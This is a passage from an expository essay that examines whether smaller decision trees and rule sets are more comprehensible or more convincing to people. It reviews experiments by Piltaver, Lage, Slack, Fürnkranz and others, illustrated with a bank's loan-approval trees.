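Some researchers have treated the number of rules or conditions in a model as interchangeable with its comprehensibility (step 5). Fürnkranz and colleagues quote a 2013 description by Cano and colleagues of a rule-learning program meant to "maximize the comprehensibility of the classifier by minimizing the number of rules" and conditions. They also describe a 2015 study of the trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility, in which Minnaert and colleagues measured comprehensibility by the number of rules.

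Suppose an experiment on trees of 4 to 12 leaves did find that people make more mistakes with larger trees. The bank's researchers still could not use it to predict how people would do with 40 leaves. The results would be compatible with mistakes continuing to rise at the same rate, levelling off once a tree is too big to memorise and everyone simply follows the paths, or jumping when the tree no longer fits on a page.

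It is also a mistake to take a correlation across a wide range of sizes and use it to rank models of nearly the same size. Suppose that across trees of all sizes, the correlation r between the number of leaves and people's error rate is 0.6, and that the two quantities jointly follow a bell curve. If we pick two trees at random, the chance that the smaller one also has the lower error rate is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

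or about 70%. The leaf count therefore picks the wrong tree about three times in ten.

Now suppose we pick only from trees of similar size, whose leaf counts are a quarter as spread out. Each extra leaf still has the same effect, but the trees differ by fewer leaves, so everything else that affects people's errors matters more by comparison. The correlation falls to about 0.18, and the chance of picking the right tree to about 56%, not much better than a coin toss. A researcher who calls a 7-leaf tree more explainable than a 9-leaf one may have similar odds of being right, even if the overall correlation is real.

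The correlation between a model's size and how well people understand it may also break down when a program searches for small models. The search can select any change that reduces size, including changes that don't help a reader, such as replacing four plain questions in a decision tree with one about a combined index. An experiment on trees not selected for size would not reveal this problem. A size measure could replace a test with people only if it predicted their performance for the sizes, readers and tasks in question, and still did so after a program had minimised it.

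### Occam's razor as a guide to accuracy

Occam's razor does not by itself show that simple models are easier to understand. In machine learning, the usual reason for preferring simple models is to avoid overfitting and so predict new cases more accurately. The razor does appeal to scientists. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a survey of 25 recent Nobel laureates in economics, almost all of whom replied that simplicity played a role in their research.

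A learning program needs some preference for simplicity. Given consistent records of 1,000 past loans, it could write 1,000 rules that each describe one applicant exactly. These would fit the past perfectly but be useless for the next applicant. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that there are fewer simple theories than complex ones, so a simple theory is less likely to fit the data by chance. With ten yes-or-no facts, there are 40 possible decision trees with one question and 12,960 with two questions per case. A program that searches the larger group has many more chances to find a tree that fits by chance.

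In a 1999 review of the use of Occam's razor, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of it. The first treats simplicity as a goal in itself. The second holds that when two models make the same number of errors on the training data, the simpler one is likely to make fewer errors on new cases. Domingos rejected the second version on theoretical and empirical grounds. In a 1994 study by Patrick Murphy and Pazzani, for example, the smallest decision trees that fitted the training data made more errors on new cases than slightly larger ones.

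Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Domingos concluded Occam's razor is still relevant to machine learning, but as a preference for more comprehensible models instead of simpler ones. This differs from the original razor only if "comprehensible" means something other than "short". Anyone who cites Domingos to support using leaf count as a measure of explainability therefore still has to show that trees with fewer leaves are more comprehensible.

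The case for larger trees has likewise been based mostly on accuracy. Robert Holte found that on the most commonly used datasets, very simple rules were almost as accurate as the trees produced by C4.5, a widely used program. Elomaa (1994), in *In Defense of C4.5*, replied that the difference was small in absolute terms but still significant. He also discussed how representative Holte's datasets were and pointed out several deficiencies of classifiers whose complexity is limited in advance.

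In his doctoral thesis, *Tools and Techniques for Decision Tree Learning* (1996), Elomaa called comprehensibility a central feature whenever a person has to review a classifier, and warned that experts will consider a classifier unreliable if they don't fully understand it. Freitas later cited Elomaa's 1994 paper for the point that people tend to resist representations that look too simple for a complicated relationship. If that is right, experts might easily understand and apply a one-question tree but still refuse to believe it because it seems implausible.

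### The case for using counts anyway

A learning program has to choose among candidate models using only criteria it can compute. With ten yes-or-no facts, the decision trees that check one fact in every case and those that check two in every case total 13,000. If 20 loan officers were each tested for five minutes on every tree, the tests would take more than 21,000 hours in total. A computer can count the leaves of all these trees almost instantly.

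*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes finding the highest-performing model at a given level of interpretability as a fundamental problem of the field. In symbols, the task is to

minimise c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ

where c(m) is the prediction error of model m, L(m) is its "interpretability loss", which is higher for models that are harder to interpret, and ℓ is the highest loss that the user will accept. A program cannot solve this problem without a formula for L. The paper's approach is to treat a model as the end of a path of small steps, such as adding one question to a tree, and to give the model the loss of the most interpretable path that leads to it. If L is simply the number of steps, it reproduces the usual complexity measures. The paper nevertheless calls complexity "an incomplete interpretability loss".

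Sometimes the explanation with fewer items is the better one. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (2025) presents an algorithm for explaining why a navigation system chose a particular route. In one of its examples, a direct road takes, say, 100 minutes, and the alternative has two legs, with many parallel roads for the first and only one road for the second. Each leg takes 49 minutes in light traffic, so the alternative is normally two minutes faster. One explanation for rejecting it is that all the parallel roads have slowed to 51 minutes, and another is that the single road on the second leg has. Either change removes the alternative's advantage. The algorithm's simplicity criterion favours the explanation with fewer roads, and most drivers would surely prefer it too. The number of roads is a fair measure of the reader's effort here because both explanations answer the same question in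 the same terms, and no item in either is harder to grasp than another.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, defends simplicity without equating it with interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can interpret directly, instead of building a separate model to explain a black box. She holds that the definition of interpretability depends on the domain. For structured data, such as a table of loan applications, she considers sparsity a useful measure in many cases because people can handle only about seven items at once. In other domains, she gives more weight to other constraints, such as monotonicity or consistency with known physical laws.

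In opinion polling, for example, adjusting results for respondents' education makes the model more complicated, but the pollster may find the adjusted results easier to explain, because anyone who knows that graduates answer polls more often will ask whether the poll accounted for it.

Rudin's position relies on the argument from working memory for some kinds of data, but it does not require using a count instead of testing with people. The bank could use both. A program could narrow the 13,000 trees to five by accuracy and leaf count, and 20 loan officers could then each spend five minutes on every one. That would take a little over eight hours of staff time in total.

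## Whether people apply smaller models more accurately

Four experiments published between 2011 and 2019 measured how well people could use models of different sizes or types. People generally took longer when a model was larger or needed more steps. It is much less clear that they also made more mistakes, which Fürnkranz and colleagues use to define comprehensibility.

### Decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves

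Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested leaf counts most directly, in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They recruited students, data-mining experts and other computing specialists in Slovenia and Croatia for an online survey of 98 questions. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered every question and 17 answered only the first group. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and reptiles, using facts such as whether they have feathers or lay eggs, so nobody needed specialist knowledge. The 11 main trees had at most 11 leaves each.

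Four of the survey's tasks had right and wrong answers.

| Task | What respondents had to work out | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Which class the tree gives to an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Which facts would have to change, and which stay the same, for the tree to put the animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
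| Discover | Which property is unusual for a class, such as being flightless for a bird | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The classify task is the closest to what a loan officer does with the bank's tree. Accuracy on it was the same for every tree, and Piltaver and colleagues attributed the few wrong answers to random slips. But there were too few mistakes to rule out an effect of size. The 69 respondents answered 30 classification questions each and made about 50 mistakes in total, fewer than two per question. The experiment could hardly have detected even a doubling of the error rate on larger trees.

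Students were about three times as likely as experts to misclassify an animal. They answered 64% of the questions on the discover task correctly, while experts answered 89% correctly. Both groups saw the same trees, so the number of leaves could not explain the difference.

The results for time were clearer. Time depended most on what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf that a person has to reach to answer a question about the tree. For a classification, this is the number of questions on the animal's path. To isolate its effect, they compared classifications that differed by one step in question depth, keeping the number of leaves and the branching factor (the number of possible answers to each question in the tree) the same. Greater depth significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons, and it increased the difficulty respondents reported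 in 16.

Question depth depends on both the tree and the case, so two applicants can have different question depths in the same tree. Suppose the bank's 40-leaf tree began by refusing anyone who was bankrupt. An officer with a bankrupt applicant would need to answer only one question, as she would with a two-leaf tree, and could skip the other 38.

Adding leaves also made respondents slower and made the questions seem harder, but only when the questions weren't trivial, and the statistical evidence was generally weaker than for question depth. The effects of leaves and question depth differed less on the validate and discover tasks, in which people have to look at more of the tree. This fits the earlier contrast between a nurse who follows one path and an auditor who has to read them all, since the number of leaves is a fair measure of the auditor's work.

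Factors unrelated to the tree's size also mattered. Respondents were slower and less accurate when the statement to be validated contained a negation, and this had a larger effect than adding leaves, depth or branches. Piltaver and colleagues also showed people pairs of trees side by side and asked which was more comprehensible, on a scale from −3 to 3. People rated a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10 by an average of 1.92 points. Their preference for a tree drawn as a diagram over the same tree printed as indented text was larger, at 2.31 points.

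### A correlation of 0.97

Piltaver and colleagues then asked the 52 remaining respondents to rate how hard each of the 11 trees was to comprehend. The average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes, 0.57 with tree depth and 0.17 with the branching factor. They concluded that the number of leaves is a valid measure of comprehensibility for trees of modest complexity.

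If every question has two answers, ranking trees by number of leaves gives the same order as ranking them by number of nodes, so the gap between 0.97 and 0.88 must come from the trees with three or four answers per question. A tree with 9 leaves has 17 nodes if each question has two answers, but only 13 if each has three. People's ratings evidently tracked the number of leaves more closely than the number of nodes.

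The paper also proposes two new measures that take account of question depth:

c₁ = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

c₂ = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ

Here n is the number of leaves, d is a leaf's depth, B is the sum of the branching factors of the questions on the path to it, and w is a weight the researcher chooses for that leaf. With all weights set to 1, the bank's 4-leaf tree has a c₁ of 8, because each leaf lies two questions down, and a c₂ of 16. If every question in a tree has two answers, c₂ is twice c₁, so the two measures can rank trees differently only when some question has more than two answers.

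The choice of weights can matter more than the choice between the measures. With equal weights, c₁ is 64 for the balanced 16-leaf tree described earlier and 135 for the lopsided one, so the balanced tree counts as simpler. If each leaf's weight is instead the share of cases that end there, c₁ becomes the average number of questions per case. That was 4 for the balanced tree and about 2 for the lopsided one, which reverses the ranking. Weights can also reflect importance. A hospital could give a high weight to the leaves for a dangerous disease, so that a tree would score well only if it reached those diagnoses quickly.

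With equal weights, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.74 for c₁ and 0.90 for c₂. Weighting by the share of cases raised the correlation for c₂ to 0.94. A plain leaf count had a higher correlation than all three, at 0.97. However, the ratings were a poor test of the new measures. The depth of the question had mattered most when people used the trees, but it could not affect the ratings because people rated each tree as a whole.

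The correlation of 0.97 is between the number of leaves and how hard people thought the trees were, not how well they used them. On the classify task, the number of leaves made no measurable difference to accuracy. The correlation also uses ratings averaged over 52 people, which removes the disagreement between them. Individual ratings were mostly within one point of the average on a five-point scale, but the number of leaves would still predict any one person's rating less well than it predicts the average.

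Chance is a smaller concern than it might seem with only 11 trees. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.89 to 0.99, although this treats the trees as a random sample, which they weren't. Piltaver and colleagues made them by growing, pruning and regrouping trees for a single set of 101 animals, so the trees resembled one another in everything except the properties under study. Across trees from different subjects, with different kinds of question, other influences on comprehensibility would also vary, and the correlation would probably be lower.

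The result is hard to apply to larger trees, mainly because the trees tested covered a narrow range of sizes. No tree received an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend". The correlation therefore shows only that among easy trees, those with more leaves seemed less easy. It does not show where trees become hard, or whether a tree with 40 leaves is much worse than one with 20. The straight-line relationship cannot continue indefinitely, because ratings cannot go past "very difficult". Piltaver and colleagues warn against generalising to more complex trees, although they also say that people rarely use large trees in practice.

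### Rule sets for imaginary aliens

A rule set can grow in several ways, and some may make it harder to follow than others. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared the effects of making rule sets longer, introducing new concepts and mentioning the same facts repeatedly. The researchers wrote the rule sets by hand and made them about aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. One version recommended food for an alien based on its mood and the circumstances, and the other recommended medicines for its symptoms. A typical food rule might recommend spices, or vegetables with grains, to a calm alien.

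Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they saw facts about an alien and chose a food or medicine that the rules would recommend. In verification, they judged whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one fact would change the answer.

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, one for each kind of complexity in each subject area. They recruited 150 people for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Of these 900 people, 367 remained in the analysis. Most of the others had two chances to answer a full set of three practice questions correctly and failed both times. The results therefore describe people who could already handle this kind of logic reasonably well, and may understate how much complexity matters to everyone else.

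The length experiments used rule sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the part of each rule that states the recommendation. The concept experiments introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, which the researchers call cognitive chunks, each a combination of conditions that recurs in the rule set. In the repetition experiments, the facts about the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules. The table gives the estimated effect of one addition of each kind on how long people took to answer correctly and on their difficulty ratings from 1 to 5.

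| Addition | Time, medicines | Time, food | Difficulty, medicines | Difficulty, food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One term in each recommendation | 2.4 s | 1.6 s | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| One more repetition | 1.9 s | 0.9 s | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Going from 2 lines to 10 thus added 8 to 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. New concepts had a statistically significant effect on time in both subject areas, but repetition had no significant effect in either. The paper is inconsistent about length. Its text reports significant effects on time only for food, but its table gives much stronger evidence for medicines, where the p-value for extra lines is below 0.0001, compared with 0.0032 for food. The text probably has the two subject areas swapped.

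None of the three kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Adding lines made almost no difference to the estimated odds of a correct answer. Going from 2 terms to 5 in each recommendation lowered those odds by roughly 30% in both subject areas, but this could be chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made. People did make significantly more mistakes on the counterfactual task than on the simulation task.

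Lage and colleagues think their instructions explain the lack of an effect on accuracy. They had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could take longer over a harder rule set. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a technical report on the same experiments, describes pilot studies in which asking people to answer quickly or within a time limit led to much lower accuracy. The researchers expect that whatever slowed people down in the main experiments would make them less accurate under a time limit. That is plausible, and it would matter to a loan officer with a queue of applicants, but the main experiments did not test it.

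### Why new concepts cost more than repetition

A new concept adds a step of reasoning, because the reader has to decide whether the concept applies to the alien, remember the result, and use it in another rule. A fact that appears in more rules only gives her more places to look. Looking was easy in these experiments because the interface printed conditions in blue and recommendations in orange.

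The design also made new concepts time-consuming. According to the technical report, participants had to use every concept to reach the answer, so that they could not skip to the relevant one. An additional concept therefore always added work, whereas many of the additional lines in a long rule set needed only a glance. This resembles the result for question depth in trees, where people's time also depended heavily on how much of the model a question required them to use. The figures of 6 seconds for a concept and 1 second for a line therefore do not hold in general. A new concept that matters only to a few unusual cases would presumably take most readers much less time.

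In half of the rule sets in the concept experiments, each concept had a name and a definition, and the rules used the name. The other half contained the full combination of conditions wherever it was needed. People were faster without the names, by 13 seconds for medicines and 8 for food, although Lage and colleagues had expected the names to save time.

This fits poorly with the simple argument that grouping items into chunks reduces the load on working memory. Chunks help people who already know them, but participants in the experiment met each concept for the first time, used it for one alien, and then moved on to different rules. They also had the rules on the screen, so they had little to remember. Lage and colleagues suggest that names might have made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. They leave open whether familiar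 concepts would do better.

The result also shows that a complexity measure can favour the version people use more slowly. Suppose a concept combines three conditions and appears in two rules. Writing it out both times takes six conditions. Naming it takes five, with three in the definition and one in each rule. A learning program that minimised the total number of conditions would therefore select the named version, which people in this experiment used more slowly. A program that minimised lines would select the unnamed version, because the definition adds a line.

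### Tables compared with trees and rules

Piltaver and Lage each tested only one type of model. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, had already compared decision tables, decision trees with two answers per question, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules. An oblique rule has conditions that combine several facts, such as whether an applicant's income minus half the loan exceeds a certain amount. In the decision tables they tested, every case fits exactly one entry. The bank's 4-leaf tree would become a table with one row for each leaf and columns for the payment record, the size of the loan, the guarantor and the decision.

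Huysmans and colleagues tested business students who had never used any of these formats. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the students had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. They answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats. In a vote after the test, they also preferred tables for ease of use.

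Piltaver and colleagues cite the experiment as agreeing with their own result that people find a tree with fewer leaves easier to understand. But its main result concerns the difference between a table and a tree, which counting rows or leaves doesn't measure. The bank's table has as many rows as its tree has leaves and makes the same decisions, so if students answer more accurately with the table, the improvement comes from the layout. Perhaps it helps that each fact has a fixed column, so a reader can find it without following branches.

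The advantage may not extend to other readers. Most of the students had presumably seen many other kinds of tables, even if they had never seen a decision table, but a branching diagram of questions may have been less familiar. Data-mining experts work with trees regularly, and the gap between experts and students in Piltaver's survey suggests that such experience makes a difference. Huysmans and colleagues also note that comprehensibility depends on the user's experience and prior knowledge.

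### Counting operations across types of model

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested the number of operations a computer performs to make a prediction, a measure that can be used to compare a tree with a linear model. Before collecting data, they registered the hypotheses that people would take longer and make more mistakes as this number rose.

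The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression is a linear model that converts its score into a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the result is at least 0.5. Each model took two to five numbers as inputs, which were labelled with letters and had no meaning.

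Participants first worked out the model's output for one set of inputs. For the logistic regression and the network, they filled in a worksheet that listed what to multiply and add at each stage. One input then changed slightly, and they had to give the new output. They could see their earlier calculations but had no worksheet to redo them. Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people can do both tasks. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so someone who guessed would be right about half the time on each task and about a quarter of the time on both.

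| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed inputs | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

People did significantly better with trees than with logistic regression or the neural network on both tasks. On the changed inputs, they did better with logistic regression than with the neural network, and their results with the network were not significantly better than guessing. On the original inputs, the difference between those two was not statistically significant.

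People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some needed more than half an hour to work through a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations for decision trees, but showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks. Slack and colleagues point out that the latter two covered a narrower range of operation counts than the trees did, so there may have been a trend that was hard to see.

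The result for trees is the clearest evidence in the four experiments that people make more mistakes with more complex models of the same type. However, the complexity in question isn't the number of leaves. In the paper's worked example, a path with 5 questions takes 17 operations and a path with 10 takes 32. The program performs three operations at each question (it looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and chooses a branch) and two more at the end. For a path with d questions, the count is therefore

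3d + 2

so it gives exactly the same ranking as the length of the path. What Slack and colleagues found for trees is that people make more mistakes on longer paths. Piltaver and colleagues had found that longer paths take more time, with only a hint of an effect on accuracy outside the classify task.

Overall accuracy also differed greatly between the two experiments. People classified 97.6% of the animals correctly in Piltaver's survey, but gave the tree's answer for only 77% of the original inputs in Slack's experiment. Some of Slack's paths may have been longer, but the participants and tasks also differed in ways that counting a model's parts doesn't capture. Piltaver's respondents worked or studied in computing and answered questions about feathers and fins, while Slack's came from the general public and compared unlabelled numbers.

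### Whether one count can serve for every type

In a shorter version of the paper for a 2019 workshop, Slack and colleagues wrote that their measure "opens the possibility of analyzing other model types" without a user study. Counts would then replace tests, which is the final step in the full argument for simplicity, but the data don't support that step yet.

Every neural network in the study by Slack and colleagues needed more operations than any of the logistic regressions, so if people did worse with networks, the cause could be the number of operations or something else about networks. Separating these explanations would require a network and a linear model with the same number of operations. Slack and colleagues did not include such pairs, because the models might have been too big to display, and they acknowledge that the question needs further work. People simulated the networks almost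 as accurately as the logistic regressions, even though the extra operations should have made the most obvious difference there.

The measure also assumes that all operations are about equally hard for people. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.99 to the power of the number of steps, or about 84% for 17 steps and 37% for 100, so the number of steps would predict accuracy for any type of model. But if the chance of a mistake is 1% when comparing two numbers and 3% when multiplying decimals, someone doing 17 multiplications has about a 60% chance of a correct answer, slightly less than someone doing 50 comparisons. A count that applied to all types of model would need a separate weight for each kind of operation, which experimenters would have to estimate by testing people.

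Some of the operations are unnecessary for a person. The worksheet for the logistic regression ended by having participants calculate

1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The result reaches 0.5 exactly when the total reaches 0, so anyone who noticed this could have skipped the calculation and looked at the sign of the total. Similarly, a computer has to check whether it has reached a leaf, but a person looking at a diagram simply sees it. The operation count measures the work of a particular program, and a person may find a shorter way to the same answer.

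### The version of the claim that fits these results

The experiments support the modest claim that smaller models of the same type are more comprehensible, mainly in that people use them faster and find them easier. They support it for small trees and short rule sets, but the number of steps needed for a particular case often matters more than the size of the whole model. There is less evidence on whether people also make fewer mistakes with smaller models. It includes the trees in Slack's experiment and a study of models for predicting housing prices. Lage and colleagues report that in the housing study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found longer models harder to simulate accurately.

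The belief that some types of model are more comprehensible than others also has some support. People did better with trees than with logistic regressions or small networks, and in the earlier experiment they did better with tables than with trees. But these rankings apply to particular layouts and readers, and none of the experiments establishes how many leaves in a tree are as hard to understand as one weight. The idea that simplicity is the same thing as explainability has the least support. People's performance changed with the layout, the wording of the question and the reader's training while the model's size stayed the same, and defining explainability by size would mean treating all of those changes as irrelevant to it.

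The bank's researchers could reasonably cite this work to predict that loan officers will be faster with the 4-leaf tree on applications that take a long path through the 40-leaf tree. They would do better to report the average number of questions per application than the number of leaves. The work doesn't show that officers will make fewer mistakes with the smaller tree, because the 40-leaf tree is well outside the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested, and accuracy hardly varied even within that range.

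Testing for mistakes would take more data than testing for speed, but not an impractical amount. If officers misapply the small tree 2% of the time and the large one 4% of the time, the researchers would need about 1,140 applications per tree for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty officers could each work through 57 applications with each tree. At the pace of Piltaver's respondents, that would take each officer a little over half an hour, though the larger tree would probably slow them down. The researchers would need more applications if some officers were consistently more careless than others.

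## Whether people find shorter explanations more convincing

A loan officer may apply a rule without mistakes and still think it a poor reason for refusing someone a loan. Studies that asked people to judge plausibility in this sense found little evidence that people generally prefer short explanations, and some found that people preferred longer ones.

### Physicians and the length of a diagnosis

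Igor Kononenko, a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, built programs that learned to diagnose patients from hospital records. One of them, Assistant, produced decision trees. He compared it with a naive Bayesian classifier, which starts from how common a diagnosis is and multiplies that probability by one ratio for each fact about the patient:

P(C | all facts) = P(C) × P(C | v₁)/P(C) × P(C | v₂)/P(C) × …

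Here C is the diagnosis and each v is a fact, such as a symptom. The method is "naive" because it treats the facts as independent once the diagnosis is known. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each fact contributes a number of bits for or against the diagnosis.

Suppose 1 in 8 patients has a certain disease. Among patients with a fever the figure is 1 in 4, and this doubling counts as 1 bit in favour of the disease. Among those with an abnormal blood test it is 1 in 2 (2 bits in favour), and among those under 40 it is 1 in 16 (1 bit against). For a feverish patient under 40 with an abnormal test, the total is 2 bits in favour, which raises the probability from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2. The physician sees all three contributions, including the one against the disease. A decision tree might have reached the same diagnosis from the blood test alone.

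In a 1993 comparison on four medical problems, Kononenko was surprised to find the naive Bayesian classifier better at explaining its decisions than the decision-tree learner Assistant. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, this was because the medical experts rejected the tree's rules as too short and preferred to see weights for all the attributes. Kononenko was more cautious in *Successive Naive Bayesian Classifier* (1993), writing that experts "appeared to prefer" the list of attribute contributions to a single if-then rule. The list could be long, since his records described each tumour patient by 17 facts and each rheumatology patient by 32.

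*Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, a later overview by Kononenko, reports that long discussions with physicians had confirmed the value of these explanations. Discussions are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, and the explanations differed in more than length. The lists gave weights and showed the evidence against a diagnosis, which a single rule leaves out. The classifier also located 51% of primary tumours correctly, against 44% for Assistant, so physicians may have been responding partly to better diagnoses.

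The same overview rates how well a method explains decisions separately from how transparent its knowledge is as a whole. It rates the naive Bayesian classifier "very good" at explaining decisions and "good" for transparency, and gives two later versions of Assistant the reverse ratings. A physician might therefore prefer a tree for studying a disease and a list of weights for understanding one patient's diagnosis.

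### A familiar subject and an unfamiliar one

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models in pairs and say which was more understandable. The models were decision trees and rule sets that several programs had produced from two small public datasets. The researchers expected the students to know something about labour contracts, the subject of one dataset, but to be unfamiliar with fitting contact lenses, the subject of the other.

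Later papers disagree about what the study found. Some cite it to show that larger models can be easier to understand, and others to show that size makes models harder to understand. The original abstract reports a negative correlation between complexity and understandability "at least for one of the two studied data sets". This is compatible with the account by Fürnkranz and colleagues, who report that students rated larger models as more comprehensible for labour contracts and smaller ones for contact lenses. Both of these later readings are wrong for the study as a whole, because size had opposite effects in the two subjects.

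Allahyari and Lavesson attributed the difference to prior knowledge, suggesting that the additional steps and attributes in the larger contract models may have helped students understand how the decision was made. That is plausible, but two datasets are too few to establish it. The datasets also differed in other ways, such as the number of attributes, with 4 for each patient in the contact lens data and 16 for each contract in the labour data. Familiarity alone can't make people favour larger models. Almost everyone knows something about animals, yet the respondents of Piltaver and colleagues rated animal trees with more leaves as harder to comprehend.

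The students said how understandable they found the models, but nobody measured whether they could use the larger models correctly or asked whether they believed them.

### Pairs of rules that differ in length

Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people directly how plausible they found different rules. They used programs to learn pairs of rules, one short and one long, with similar predictive quality. The rules covered which mushrooms are poisonous, which cities have a high quality of living, which countries have many traffic accidents, and which films get good reviews. The researchers chose these subjects because lay people could follow a rule about them but not reliably tell whether it was true, so participants would have to rely on common sense.

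In one pair, the shorter rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the longer rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. Participants chose between the two on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The instructions defined "plausible" with dictionary phrases such as "seeming reasonable or probable" and told participants they didn't have to check the facts. The participants were workers in the United States, Britain and Canada who earned 7 cents per judgement.

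The researchers collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs in the main experiment. They then repeated it with new quiz questions to screen out people who misunderstood the word "and". After this screening, they reported correlations only for the two subjects in which length had made a difference.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Kendall's tau | Judgements after screening | Tau after screening |
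|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 150 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 180 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 400 | not reported |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 164 | not reported |

Kendall's tau is calculated by comparing every pair of judgements. It is the number of pairs in which the larger advantage in length went with the stronger preference, minus the number in which it went with the weaker one, divided by the total number of pairs. A positive value means that people favoured longer rules. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.37 means that the larger advantage in length went with the stronger preference in a little over two thirds of the pairs, and a tau of 0.20 means that it did so in 60%.

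The results for traffic and films were not statistically significant. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about −0.01 to 0.11 for traffic and from about −0.11 to 0.09 for films. So even where people didn't favour longer rules, they had at most a weak preference for shorter ones.

The mushroom result is the largest but also rests on the fewest rules. The 250 judgements came from 84 people who saw the same 10 pairs, so they were not 250 independent tests of length. If a few of the short rules were odd, participants could have rejected them for their content rather than their length. Someone who has never smelled a mushroom for anise may trust a rule about four visible features more than a rule about that smell, regardless of length. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of subjects may have influenced some results, and that they tested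 no experts.

### Misreading "and"

One possible reason for preferring longer rules comes from a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983). They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked which was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of participants chose the second. This is the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description can't be more probable than the first:

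P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller)

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake to what they called the representativeness heuristic. People judge how probable something is by how well it fits their mental picture, and Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. A longer rule might seem more plausible for the same reason, if its extra conditions fit the reader's picture of a poisonous mushroom or a pleasant city.

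The word "and" may also mislead people. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, most guests will be one or the other, not both. A reader who interprets a rule about "European capitals and university towns" the same way will think it covers more cities than a rule about European capitals alone, but it covers fewer because a city must be both.

To control for misunderstanding of "and", Fürnkranz and colleagues added quiz questions in which one of the rules had conditions that nothing could meet together. A participant who understood "and" would prefer the other rule. With these questions added, the share of participants who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for quality of living and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms.

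Among people who passed the quiz, the preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of living. It fell from 0.20 to −0.03, and a rough calculation that treats the judgements as independent suggests this is unlikely to be chance. For mushrooms it fell from 0.37 to 0.28, which could be chance, and the remaining preference was still highly significant. Misreading "and" therefore probably explains the quality-of-living result but can't fully explain the mushroom result. Even the quality-of-living result is uncertain, because the quiz may have removed careless readers as well as people who misunderstood "and".

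Adding a condition to a rule differs from adding a detail about Linda. The detail about Linda is part of the claim that people have to judge, so it gives the claim another way to be false. Adding a condition to an exceptionless rule can't make it false, and could make a false rule true. If every mushroom that smells of anise is edible, then every mushroom that smells of anise and has a single ring is edible too. Someone who finds the longer rule more likely to be true is therefore not committing the conjunction fallacy. It would be a mistake, though, to think that the longer rule applies to more cases.

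Longer rules may also seem more plausible because they give readers more chances to find a condition they consider relevant. Fürnkranz and colleagues had other participants rate the relevance of individual features or conditions, then compared these ratings with the earlier preferences. For quality of living, the relevance of a rule's best condition had a tau of 0.31 with plausibility. For mushrooms, the relevance of the rule's most relevant feature had a tau of 0.27, while the average relevance of its features had a tau of −0.11. One convincing condition seems to have been enough. If each condition independently has a 30% chance of striking a reader as relevant, a rule with four conditions has a 76% chance of containing at least one that does.

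This could also explain the result for traffic. One rule in the experiment predicted a low risk of accidents for Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries established in 2006, but neither condition gives a reader any reason to expect safe roads.

### Rules that discriminate and rules that characterise

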